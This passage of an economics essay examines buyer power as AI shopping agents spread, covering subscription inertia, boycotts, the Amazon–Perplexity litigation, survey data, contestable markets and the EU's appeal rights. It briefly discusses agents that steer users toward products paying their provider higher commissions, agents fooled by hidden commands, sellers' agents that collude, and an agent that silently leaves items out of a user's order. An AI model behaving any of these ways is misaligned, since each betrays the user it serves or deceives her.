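People may keep paying for a subscription after they stop wanting it. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) examined this using records from a large payment card network. When a bank replaces a card, the number that a subscription service has on file may stop working, and the subscriber must then actively renew or let the service lapse. Cancellations were much higher in those months for all ten services studied. Replacing a card does not change the service itself, so many of the people who cancelled had probably stopped wanting it earlier.

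They estimate that this inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenue from a given group of subscribers. Suppose that each month one in ten subscribers to a $10-a-month service loses interest, and that each of those then has a one in ten chance per month of cancelling. The average subscriber pays for ten months that she wants and ten that she doesn't, so the seller collects $200 instead of $100. The increase varies widely, from 14% to more than 200%, according to NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, which summarises an earlier version of the research.

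Inertia can persist even when larger sums are at stake. The economist Benjamin Handel found that employees of a large American firm lost about $2,000 a year on average by staying in health plans that no longer suited them. But when he simulated more careful choices, the employees as a group ended up worse off. Healthier people moved to cheaper plans, which left sicker people in the generous one and drove up its price. Better individual choices can therefore harm a market that relies on pooling risks.

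### What boycotts achieve

An organised boycott can lower prices quickly. In 2011 Israelis called a boycott of cottage cheese on Facebook. The price of this staple had risen steeply since 2006, and it fell almost at once. The economists Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel estimated that demand at the start would have been 30% higher without the boycott. Six years later, prices were still lower than buyers' sensitivity to price could explain. This suggests that the dairies feared another boycott, a lawsuit or new price regulation.

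The American beer Bud Light became the target of a boycott in April 2023 after the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney promoted it. Over the next three months, its sales were about 28% below those of the same months in earlier years, according to the marketing researchers Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu. They had also studied Goya, a food company whose chief executive praised President Trump in 2020. Calls to boycott Goya provoked a campaign to buy its products instead. Its sales rose by 22%, but the increase disappeared within three weeks.

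The effect of a boycott is hard to measure. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated that American anger at France over the Iraq war cut weekly sales of French wine by 26% at its peak in 2003, and by 13% over six months. But Orley Ashenfelter, Stephen Ciccarella and Howard Shatz looked at nearly 4,700 wines and found no effect. They pointed out that sales of French wine always drop after the winter holidays and had already been declining for years.

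Beer drinkers could switch to a similar beer on the same shelf, and cottage cheese buyers could go without for a while. Something that reaches people only inside other products, such as computing or machine parts, is much harder to boycott unless a label identifies it. When Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira put Fair Trade labels on coffee in 26 American supermarkets, sales rose by almost 10% compared with a placebo label. But when the price of the cheaper labelled coffee rose by 9%, its sales fell by 30%.

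### Whether wants are people's own

Exit also puts less pressure on sellers who can shape what buyers want. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that sellers do this. If a firm creates a desire through advertising and then satisfies it, the sale is poor evidence that production serves people, because the desire would not exist without the production. Galbraith called this the dependence effect.

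Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn almost all their wants from others, except perhaps those for food, shelter and sex. Nobody is born wanting novels, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. He accepted that producers try to influence taste, but thought no single producer could determine it, since each is only one influence among many.

The evidence on advertising mostly favours Hayek. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman studied 288 brands of packaged goods and estimated that doubling a typical brand's television advertising raised its sales by about 1%. However, this measures competition between brands and doesn't test Galbraith's broader suspicion that advertising as a whole makes people want more goods.

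Hayek's argument is harder to apply to recommendation systems. A shop's recommendation system ranks many sellers' products and adjusts the ranking to each visitor's clicks, so on that site it is not just one influence among many. In an experiment by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, participants were willing to pay more for songs with high ratings, which they believed were personal recommendations but were in fact assigned at random. A shop that treats purchases influenced by its recommendations as evidence of taste will recommend more of the same. It is still uncertain how far such loops change what people want over years, as opposed to what they buy today.

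### The case for personal agents

Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, thinks AI will shift the balance towards buyers. In notes that Cowen (2026) published in October in *The economics of agents*, Collison writes that companies can study a decision far longer than their customers can. His example is the overpriced insurance that travel sites offer at the end of a booking. A traveller thinks about it for a few seconds, while the company may have tested the offer for months. A personal agent could check the price against an ordinary policy every time.

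Collison expects some pricing tricks to stop working, because an agent would find every coupon and cancel every unused subscription. His larger claim is that if everyone spent at least ten hours researching each purchase, firms would gain more from improving products and less from promoting them. He does not know whether agents would all settle on the same few winners or spread purchases more widely as they learned each user's tastes. His company, Stripe, sells payment services to online merchants and AI companies, so he has a stake in the growth of agent shopping, but he says which of his claims are guesses.

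If inertia doubles a service's revenue, as the subscription research suggests, agents that removed it would halve the service's income from each group of subscribers. To recover that income, the service would have to charge the remaining users twice as much, and some of them would leave. People who forget to cancel now subsidise people who don't, and Collison says he is unsure who would end up paying. Cowen adds that sellers' agents may collude in ways that are hard to detect, possibly without the merchants intending it, though he expects this collusion to break down and prices to drop suddenly when it does.

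Agents could also help with prices that differ between customers. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes a test in which Consumer Reports and another campaign group asked 437 volunteers to buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one Washington supermarket, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Those charged the highest price paid 20% more than those charged the lowest, and had no way of knowing it. Instacart said it had varied prices at random without using personal data, and it ended the tests within two weeks of the report. An agent provider with many users could compare prices this way every day, if it chose to.

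AI already makes it easier for some shoppers to switch retailers, even without agents paying for anything. According to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*, 45% of consumers who shop with AI have bought from a retailer they had never tried before. That figure relies on what people remember and covers only those who already use AI to shop.

### Who the agent works for

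Collison's argument depends on agents being on the consumer's side. According to Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues in *The Coasean Singularity?*, that requires an agent to be capable, to know what its user wants, and to act on that faithfully. (One of the five economists, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon.) Knowing what the user wants is easy for some tasks. A person selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a person buying one may care about dozens of things, including some she could not list. The economists therefore expect people to delegate simpler decisions first.

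How faithfully a shopping agent serves its user depends partly on who pays for it. Suppose an agent compares two equally good coffee grinders. One costs $80 and its maker pays the agent's provider a 10% commission, while the other costs $70 and its maker pays 2%. Recommending the more expensive one earns the provider $8 instead of $1.40 and costs the user an extra $10. Eight in ten merchants in the PYMNTS study expect to pay commissions on agents' sales. Meta's shopping assistant, Muse, is free to users, according to The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies*, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Someone other than the user therefore has to cover Muse's costs, though this does not prove that it favours advertisers.

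An agent that charged its user a fee would have less reason to favour sellers, but it could still be gullible, as the experiments with platform labels and hidden commands showed. It is also unclear whether serving the user means following her orders or protecting her interests. An agent that left cigarettes out of a smoker's order without telling her might serve her interests, but it would also overrule her. In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein (2025) thinks AI "choice engines" could help people avoid choices that hurt them later, such as buying a cheap car that burns too much fuel. He warns that the same tools could exploit people's biases, and he wants legal safeguards and a high degree of freedom of choice.

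### Amazon and Perplexity

Even an agent that faithfully serves its user is of little use if shops block it. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can place orders for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping and for refusing to stop. In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to stay out of customers' password-protected accounts, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

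On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. It held that when a user gives the agent a task, the user, not Perplexity, is accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal hacking law (the law firm Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). No federal appeals court had previously ruled on how that law applies to AI agents (the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). In September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

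Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, which Meta had declined to withdraw from Amazon's store. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. A message told Muse's users that the agent's access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed." Few customers can have had agents in mind when they accepted those conditions. Amazon was citing the consent they gave with a click when opening an account to override their later, more deliberate consent to an agent shopping for them.

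At the start of December, a judge dismissed some of the amended claims against Perplexity but let those about its iPhone and iPad assistant go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The injunction against Comet has not been restored, and the case continues.

Perplexity says the dispute is about advertising, which brought Amazon $68.6 billion in 2025. "AI agents don't have eyeballs," its lawyers wrote in a filing quoted in Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026). Amazon denied that its concern was missed advertising and said customers would miss out on cheaper products and faster delivery. Amazon also complains that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Better software could settle these complaints. If Amazon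 still refused an agent that identified itself and handled logins safely, Perplexity's explanation would look much stronger. Amazon's chief executive has said he expects to work with outside agents eventually, but the company is developing its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

Other shops have made different decisions about how much access to give AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), and shoppers are pressing them to allow more. Amazon's refusal matters more than most because more than half of the people who now use AI for research they once did on Amazon still finish the purchase there.

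### Why OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people pay for a product without leaving ChatGPT. The company removed it in March 2026. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the first version was not flexible enough, and that merchants would use their own checkouts while ChatGPT helped people find products.

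Etsy saw few sales through Instant Checkout, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). Walmart's Daniel Danker said that shoppers bought products sold inside the chatbot at a third of the rate of those that required a click to Walmart's website. He thought customers feared that paying for items one at a time would bring them five boxes instead of one. Only around a dozen merchants on Shopify, a platform that hosts online shops, were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Tech Times reports that OpenAI had not built a way to collect sales tax or to track stock at scale.

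Shops had their own reasons for holding back. Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research firm Circana, asked why a retailer would let someone else control its customers and turn it into a supplier of interchangeable goods. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* notes that Amazon had announced its investment in OpenAI five days before the feature disappeared, but the weak sales are enough to explain its removal.

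OpenAI offered to take over a step of shopping, people mostly declined, and OpenAI withdrew the offer within six months. This is a clear case of buyers disciplining an AI company. It is weaker evidence that people object to delegation itself, because the tool was clumsy and could not handle a full basket.

### Who would let AI buy for them

Surveys suggest that people are reluctant to let AI spend money without their approval, with one exception. In April 2026 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how much they would let an AI agent spend without their final approval. Most, 56%, would not let it shop for them at all, and another 24% would want to approve every purchase. Coupons in the News' *Shoppers Are Skeptical About Letting AI Do Their Spending And Saving* reports a later YouGov survey about holiday shopping and one by Wildfire Systems, a shopping rewards company. The Paypers' *Zeta survey on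 AI holiday shopping* covers only people who already shop with AI. The exception is a survey for the marketing agency Croud, described in ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026).

| Survey, 2026 | What people would allow without approving it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | Purchases above $25 | 10% |
| YouGov, holiday shopping | A purchase made without asking first | 4% |
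| Wildfire | A payment without their direct involvement | 5% |
| PYMNTS, December | A purchase by an agent on its own | 6% |
| Zeta, people who shop with AI | Holiday gifts within a budget | 9% |
| Croud, August | A purchase of some kind | 69% |

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the surveys asked. A person who would let software reorder washing powder and nothing else could answer yes to Croud's question and no to most of the others. Answers varied even within Wildfire's survey, where only 5% trusted AI with a payment in general, but more than a fifth were happy for it to buy groceries or household items without asking. The companies behind these surveys also sell marketing, payment or shopping services, so none of them is disinterested.

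People also want somebody to answer for mistakes. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 68% of American adults use an AI agent at least weekly, but half are uncomfortable with one using their card details. Among those with an opinion on who should be responsible for a fraudulent purchase, 65% named the company behind the agent and 14% named themselves. SEON sells fraud prevention. (The law on agents' purchases belongs to the section on regulation.)

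### Disapproval and consent

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of adults said so, while 27% called the pace about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said too fast. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). This looks like a settled opinion, because two pollsters got nearly the same answer eight months apart with differently worded questions.

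People who use AI do not necessarily consent to its pace, since they can find a tool useful and still dislike what is happening around it. In YouGov's April survey, 81% of Americans had used AI at some point. If that figure and the 64% who think AI is developing too fast are both about right, at least 45% of adults belong to both groups. About a quarter of adults use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 38% of employed adults use them for work, where the choice may not be entirely theirs.

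But a survey answer isn't a refusal either, because respondents give nothing up and commit to no policy. In CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Those wishes conflict unless China slows down too. People who answer "too fast" also include those worried about their jobs, their children or human extinction, who would want different remedies.

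The polls refute the claim that the public has endorsed the present pace by buying the products. About eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, but few think either main party handles AI better than the other, so voters have no obvious way to act on that opinion. Shopping doesn't give them one either. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, fears that self-driving lorries will take his job, and the Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The firms that buy freight will decide whether that happens, and he can't influence them through his own purchases because he isn't their customer.

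### Choice needs money

Buyers can put pressure on a firm by leaving only if they have money to spend. Moody's estimates that the top tenth of American earners account for 49% of consumer spending and the bottom four fifths for 41%, though these figures are disputed. If they are roughly right, a boycott by most of the population could cost a firm less than losing its richest customers.

Transfers would change those weights. Suppose the government took 20% of everyone's spending and paid it back in equal amounts. Based on Moody's figures, the bottom four fifths' share of spending would rise from 41% to 49%, and the top tenth's share would fall from 49% to 41%. With total spending near $22 trillion, the levy would raise about $4.4 trillion a year, not far below what the federal government collected in 2025, and each person would receive roughly $13,000. This assumes that people spend all the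 money they have after the levy and the payment.

Markets respond when poor people get money. In rural Kenya, the economist Dennis Egger and colleagues gave one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 households in randomly chosen villages. Recipients bought more, and so did neighbours who had received nothing, because the money went to local businesses. Prices barely rose, and each dollar added about $2.50 to the local economy. In an American trial by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and raised their monthly spending by about $310. Most people in both places still earned a living, and no trial has tested transfers as almost all of a whole population's income. In the layoff model, transfers don't change firms' reasons to automate.

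Shared ownership is the main alternative, because dividends would grow with the profits of automated firms. Alaska has run a version since 1982, paying each resident an annual dividend from a fund that invests its oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Like a basic income, such dividends depend on political support.

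Shares in people's own names are harder for a government to withhold. The United States now puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the time the child turns 18, enough for a dividend of perhaps $100 a year. If the grants were larger, people who needed cash would sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and within a few years managers and a small number of rich investors controlled much of Russian industry. A rule against selling would have prevented that, but it would also have left poor families with wealth they could not spend.

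## Contestability: what happens when markets and decisions are opened to challenge

A customer's money gives her little influence if only one firm sells what she needs, and many people affected by software are not customers. "Contestability" refers to a remedy for each problem. Market contestability is how easily a new seller can enter a market and take customers from existing sellers. The right to contest is a person's right to have an automated decision about them explained, reviewed or reversed, whether or not they are a customer.

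### Hit-and-run entry

Around 1980 the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig worked out how a market would behave if firms could enter it freely and leave at no cost. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, counts entry as free even if it is expensive, as long as the newcomer has access to the same technology as the existing firm and customers think its product is just as good. Leaving costs nothing if the newcomer can sell or reuse everything it bought, with no loss beyond ordinary wear.

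Suppose one airline flies a route once a day with 100 passengers. The plane's lease, the crew and the fuel cost $10,000 a day, so the airline breaks even at a fare of $100. If it charges $130, a rival can lease a plane, charge $125, take all the passengers and earn $2,500 a day. When the first airline cuts its fare, the rival returns the plane and keeps its profit. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. Any fare above $100 would attract a rival, so the airline charges $100 and earns no excess profit, even though nobody else flies the route. A badly run airline also attracts entry, because a rival with lower costs can undercut it.

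This result fails when firms have sunk costs, which they cannot get back when they leave the market. Tye (1989) distinguishes these from fixed costs, which do not change with the amount a firm produces. An airline's lease on a plane is a fixed cost but not a sunk one if the airline can return the plane, while the cost of advertising a new route is sunk.

Suppose the rival has to spend $20,000 on advertising, and the first airline takes four days to cut its fare. In that time the rival carries 400 passengers. It recovers the advertising only if it earns more than $50 on each of them, so the first airline can safely charge up to $150. In general,

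safe margin = sunk cost ÷ customers the newcomer serves before the existing firm reacts

If the first airline's software changes fares overnight, the rival gets only one day and 100 passengers, and the margin the first airline can charge without attracting entry rises from $50 to $200. Few passengers might pay a $300 fare, so the threat of entry would hardly limit the price. Fast pricing software can therefore protect an existing firm even if the software never learns to collude.

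Baumol wrote that real markets are "rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable" and offered the theory as a benchmark. He also proved that free entry can be wasteful. Suppose a firm builds a plant for today's demand and extends it later. To keep out a rival who would build once and never expand, the firm must keep its early prices low and recover the cost of the extension from later customers. But a small extension costs more per unit than one big plant, so when the firm expands, a newcomer can build a big plant and undercut it, even though the old plant still works.

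### What airlines showed

The United States began deregulating airline fares and routes in 1978, and economists saw airlines as a natural test of the theory because they can move planes between routes. If the threat of entry were enough to keep fares down, fares would not depend on how many airlines flew a route. In 1983, however, David Graham, Daniel Kaplan and David Sibley found higher fares on more concentrated routes. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later found that airlines well placed to enter a route lowered its fares, but by much less than airlines already flying it. By 1986 Baumol and Willig thought that lorries, barges and perhaps buses fitted their theory better than airlines did.

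The threat of entry can still matter when it comes from a particular rival. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson studied routes where Southwest, a low-cost airline, had started serving the airports at both ends but did not yet fly between them. The existing airlines cut their fares, and more than half of Southwest's total effect on fares came before its first flight on the route. Southwest had already paid for staff and advertising at both airports, so adding the route required little further sunk cost.

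Airline deregulation lowered fares overall, by roughly a fifth according to Winston's estimates. But after many mergers, four airlines now carry about two thirds of domestic traffic, so the legal freedom to enter the market did not keep the industry open.

### Numbers and bank data that customers can take with them

Regulators can also make it easier for customers to leave a supplier. From 1993 American businesses could keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone company, and Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI responded by cutting prices. In theory, easier switching may not reduce prices, because although a seller can overcharge locked-in customers, the prospect of doing so also gives it a reason to offer newcomers a bargain.

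Mobile customers got the same right in late 2003. Minjung Park estimated that prices then fell by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. The reform helped heavy users most, probably because companies compete hardest for them.

Open banking lets customers share their account data with other firms. Britain's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to allow it, starting in 2018, and by mid-2025 about 15 million people and small businesses were using it. Tania Babina and colleagues found that venture capital deals in financial technology rose by about half after governments adopted such policies. Open banking has made it easier for firms to offer services around the bank account than to win the account itself. Most users have kept their bank and added a budgeting app or a new way to pay, and Britain's account-switching service moves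 only about a million accounts a year.

### The Digital Markets Act after two years

Since March 2024 the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to open parts of their systems to rivals. There are seven gatekeepers, including Apple, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the law had made digital markets fairer and more contestable and needed no revision. The Commission proposed and enforces the law, so the evidence in the accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) is more useful than the review's conclusion.

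| What gatekeepers must allow | What the Commission reported |
|---|---|
| A choice of browser on phones | Aloha, a small browser, reported a 250% surge in new users; Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France |
| Refusing to have personal data combined across services | At some gatekeepers more than 45% of users refuse, and in some cases up to 90% |
| Moving personal data to another service | Thousands of users do so, and about 40 outside companies have connected |
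| Access for outside developers to phone and computer features | Apple met 22 requests and Microsoft seven; Alphabet, with more than 50 requests, met none |
| Messaging between rival apps | Two new services can exchange messages with WhatsApp |

The browser companies supplied the browser figures, which measure growth from a small base. A browser that doubles its share from 1% to 2% does not threaten the market leader. The thousands of people who moved their data are a tiny share of a union of about 450 million. By far the largest response came where users could refuse on a screen already in front of them. Moving data takes effort, and people have to know they can do it.

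The Commission reports no effect on the prices consumers pay, and says some effects are not yet observable. Compliance has also been slow. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaking the rules. Four other investigations were still open when it published the review. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, agrees that people have more choice but says the big companies too often circumvent the rules. Gatekeepers complain of high costs and security risks, and say regulators overestimate the demand for access.

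### Entry into the AI industry

Training an AI model is a sunk cost, since a developer cannot resell an outdated model for what it cost to make. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. If a $1 billion model stays competitive for six months, it has to earn about $5.5 million a day above its running costs to pay for its training, a risk few newcomers can take.

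The price of a given level of AI performance has meanwhile fallen sharply. On a test of general knowledge, Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Cheaper chips and better software explain part of this drop, and even a monopolist would pass on some of those savings. Data on profit margins would show more clearly how much of the drop came from competition.

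Entry has clearly lowered prices in at least one case. In May 2024 DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company, released a very cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Within weeks Alibaba had cut some of its prices by up to 97% and Baidu had made two models free. As with the airlines, cuts of that size came only after a rival actually entered the market.

The market for access to open-weight models comes close to meeting Baumol's conditions for contestability, because a company can enter by renting chips instead of training a model, charge slightly more than its running costs, and leave when the profit disappears. This holds down the price of whatever the best open model can do, but not the price of abilities that only the newest closed models have. This effect lasts only as long as somebody keeps paying to train models and giving them away.

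A few companies own most of the rented chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63% of the world cloud market in early 2026, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. An AI company that rents from them avoids a sunk cost but depends on firms that sell AI themselves. In June the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. The Commission cited high switching costs and said the companies' AI tools had become a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud. A final decision was still pending at the end of November.

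Hadfield and Koh give further reasons to expect concentration. AI agents produce data as they work, and their developers can use it to improve every copy. A newcomer without that data has a worse product, which violates Baumol's condition that entrants start with no disadvantage in quality. Agents of the same type may also work better with one another, so buyers would prefer whichever type is already common. And if agents make large organisations easier to coordinate, firms may expand into many industries at once. In a model they cite, the economy moves suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones. They add that large firms need not have market power or harm consumers. On Baumol's theory, whether they do would depend on whether new firms could still enter.

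### Moving an agent to a rival

A user who has spent months with one AI agent may find it hard to leave. Suppose it would take her five hours to teach a new agent her tastes and reconnect her accounts, and she values her time at $20 an hour. Her current provider can then raise its price or favour certain sellers, and switching won't be worthwhile until this costs her more than $100. If she could move everything in 15 minutes, the threshold would be $5.

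She would also need to move the agent's memory. European data protection law already lets people take the personal data they have "provided" to a company. Regulators read this to include records of what a person did while using a service, but not the conclusions the company drew from them. An agent's conclusions may be the most valuable part of its memory, such as that she will accept a long stopover to save $80 but not $30. A service called Fabric already collects people's data from the large platforms, turns it into a description of the person and passes it to the AI agents they choose, but it can use only what the platforms release.

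The agent also needs permission to act on her phone. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android as its own Gemini by August 2027. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) describes 11 features, including the microphone, the camera and the ability to operate other apps by imitating taps and typing. Google may require certification by an outside body for five of them. A certified assistant can draft emails in Gmail, send text messages and make calls.

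Google is not allowed to withdraw an assistant's certificate, but it decides who can issue certificates and can drop an issuer. Rivals therefore still depend partly on its judgement, though the Commission must see any change to the terms two months beforehand. From January 2027, a second order will let competing search engines, and chatbots that search the web, buy some of Google's search data, according to Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026). That should reduce a newcomer's disadvantage in quality, which easier switching would not do.

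### People a contestable market does not answer to

Even a perfectly contestable market responds only to people who buy. In Baumol's theory, any unnecessary cost invites entry, and a newcomer can treat any cost that customers won't pay for as unnecessary. Suppose the airline in the example spends $5 per passenger on quieter engines to spare people under its flight path, but passengers value the quiet at only $1. A rival with noisy planes can charge $4 less and take the route. A protected monopolist could have afforded the quieter engines, but nothing would have forced it to buy them.

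Free entry also reduces an owner's freedom to run a business by her own values. A café owner can close on Sundays, or keep a barista whom a machine could replace, only while no one opens a cheaper café next door. AI makes such a competitor more likely, because a newcomer can start without staff, while the existing firm would have to dismiss people to match its costs. In the layoff model, too, extra competitors increase excess automation. Easier entry may therefore lower prices for customers but also speed up changes that many of them tell pollsters are happening too fast.

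Baumol held that leaving a market should be as free as entering it, and criticised a proposal in Congress to require plants to give two years' notice and pay a year's severance and three years of taxes before closing. He had a point, since firms are less likely to enter a market that is expensive to leave. But severance pay is also one of the few things that make a firm consider its workers' losses when it decides whether to close a plant. Removing every exit cost would encourage entry but leave workers with less protection.

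### The right to contest a decision

Someone denied a loan, a job or a benefit cannot protest by refusing to buy. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on the contract or consent exemption, the person still has the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

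AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, describes the present rule as a general ban with listed exceptions and objects to a Commission plan to loosen it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also opposed the change. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states no longer includes the change.

Courts have read Article 22 broadly. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had reached her score, it argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise firms could have avoided the rule by having one company calculate the score and another issue the decision.

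In a second case, an Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but a mathematical formula would not. If the credit agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show them to a court or regulator, which decides what she may see.

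A decision can still count as automated under the rule even if a person signs off on it. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed the accounts of drivers it had dismissed for alleged fraud. In April 2023 the court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. A lower court later held that Uber had not fully complied and owed €584,000 in penalties.

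Article 22 covers only decisions about a particular person. It would not have helped the singers whose royalties shrank. Nor would it have helped the German motorists who paid a few cents more per litre, because the software set one price for everybody. A person living under a flight path has no such decision to contest either.

### What appeals achieve

American health insurance, where both staff and software decide claims, shows how people use appeals. KFF, a health research organisation, found that in 2023 insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private form of the public insurance for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals. In the marketplace for people who buy their own insurance, patients appealed against fewer than 1% of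 refused claims, and insurers reversed 44% of those.

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win by sending a missing document, so a high success rate on appeal does not show that most refusals were wrong. In Medicare Advantage, about 306,000 refusals were reversed, just under 10% of all refusals. If the unchallenged refusals had been overturned at the same rate, there would have been 2.6 million reversals. The true number of bad refusals is probably between the two, and estimating it would require reviewing a random sample.

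Few appeals also mean little pressure on the decision-maker. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 treatments costing $1,000 each, 12 patients appeal, and 10 of them win. The insurer pays $10,000 for those 10 treatments and saves $90,000 on the rest. Ignoring the cost of handling appeals, careless refusals would remain profitable unless the insurer also paid a penalty of about $9,000 for each reversal.

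People can't appeal a decision if they learn about it too late. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse claimants of fraud. The agency sent many of the notices to online accounts that people no longer checked, so they missed the deadline to appeal. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone, it found that 93% of the accusations were wrong.

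Winning an appeal may change nothing for anyone else. From 2015, Australia's government used software to look for overpaid benefits in a scheme known as Robodebt. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she was claiming. When she received a letter, she had to prove otherwise.

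In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in five cases that income averaging could not establish a debt. The tribunal did not publish the rulings. The government did not challenge them, but it kept sending the letters. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019. Days later it conceded a Federal Court test case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized. It later refunded about A$750 million to some 380,000 people, most of whom had never appealed.

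## Regulation: the record of rules for automated markets

A general rule can help people who never challenge a decision, as the Robodebt refunds did, as long as somebody enforces it. Many of the rules proposed for automated markets don't exist yet. By December 2026 American legislators had passed laws on pricing software and on AI's legal status, but public registers of AI agents and separate markets for them were still proposals.

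### Contracts that nobody read

The law has long accepted contracts that no person reviewed. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It lets two parties' "electronic agents" make a valid contract even if no individual knew what the software did, so a household whose agent orders a coffee grinder has bought it. The UN's trade law commission adopted a similar model law for other countries in 2024.

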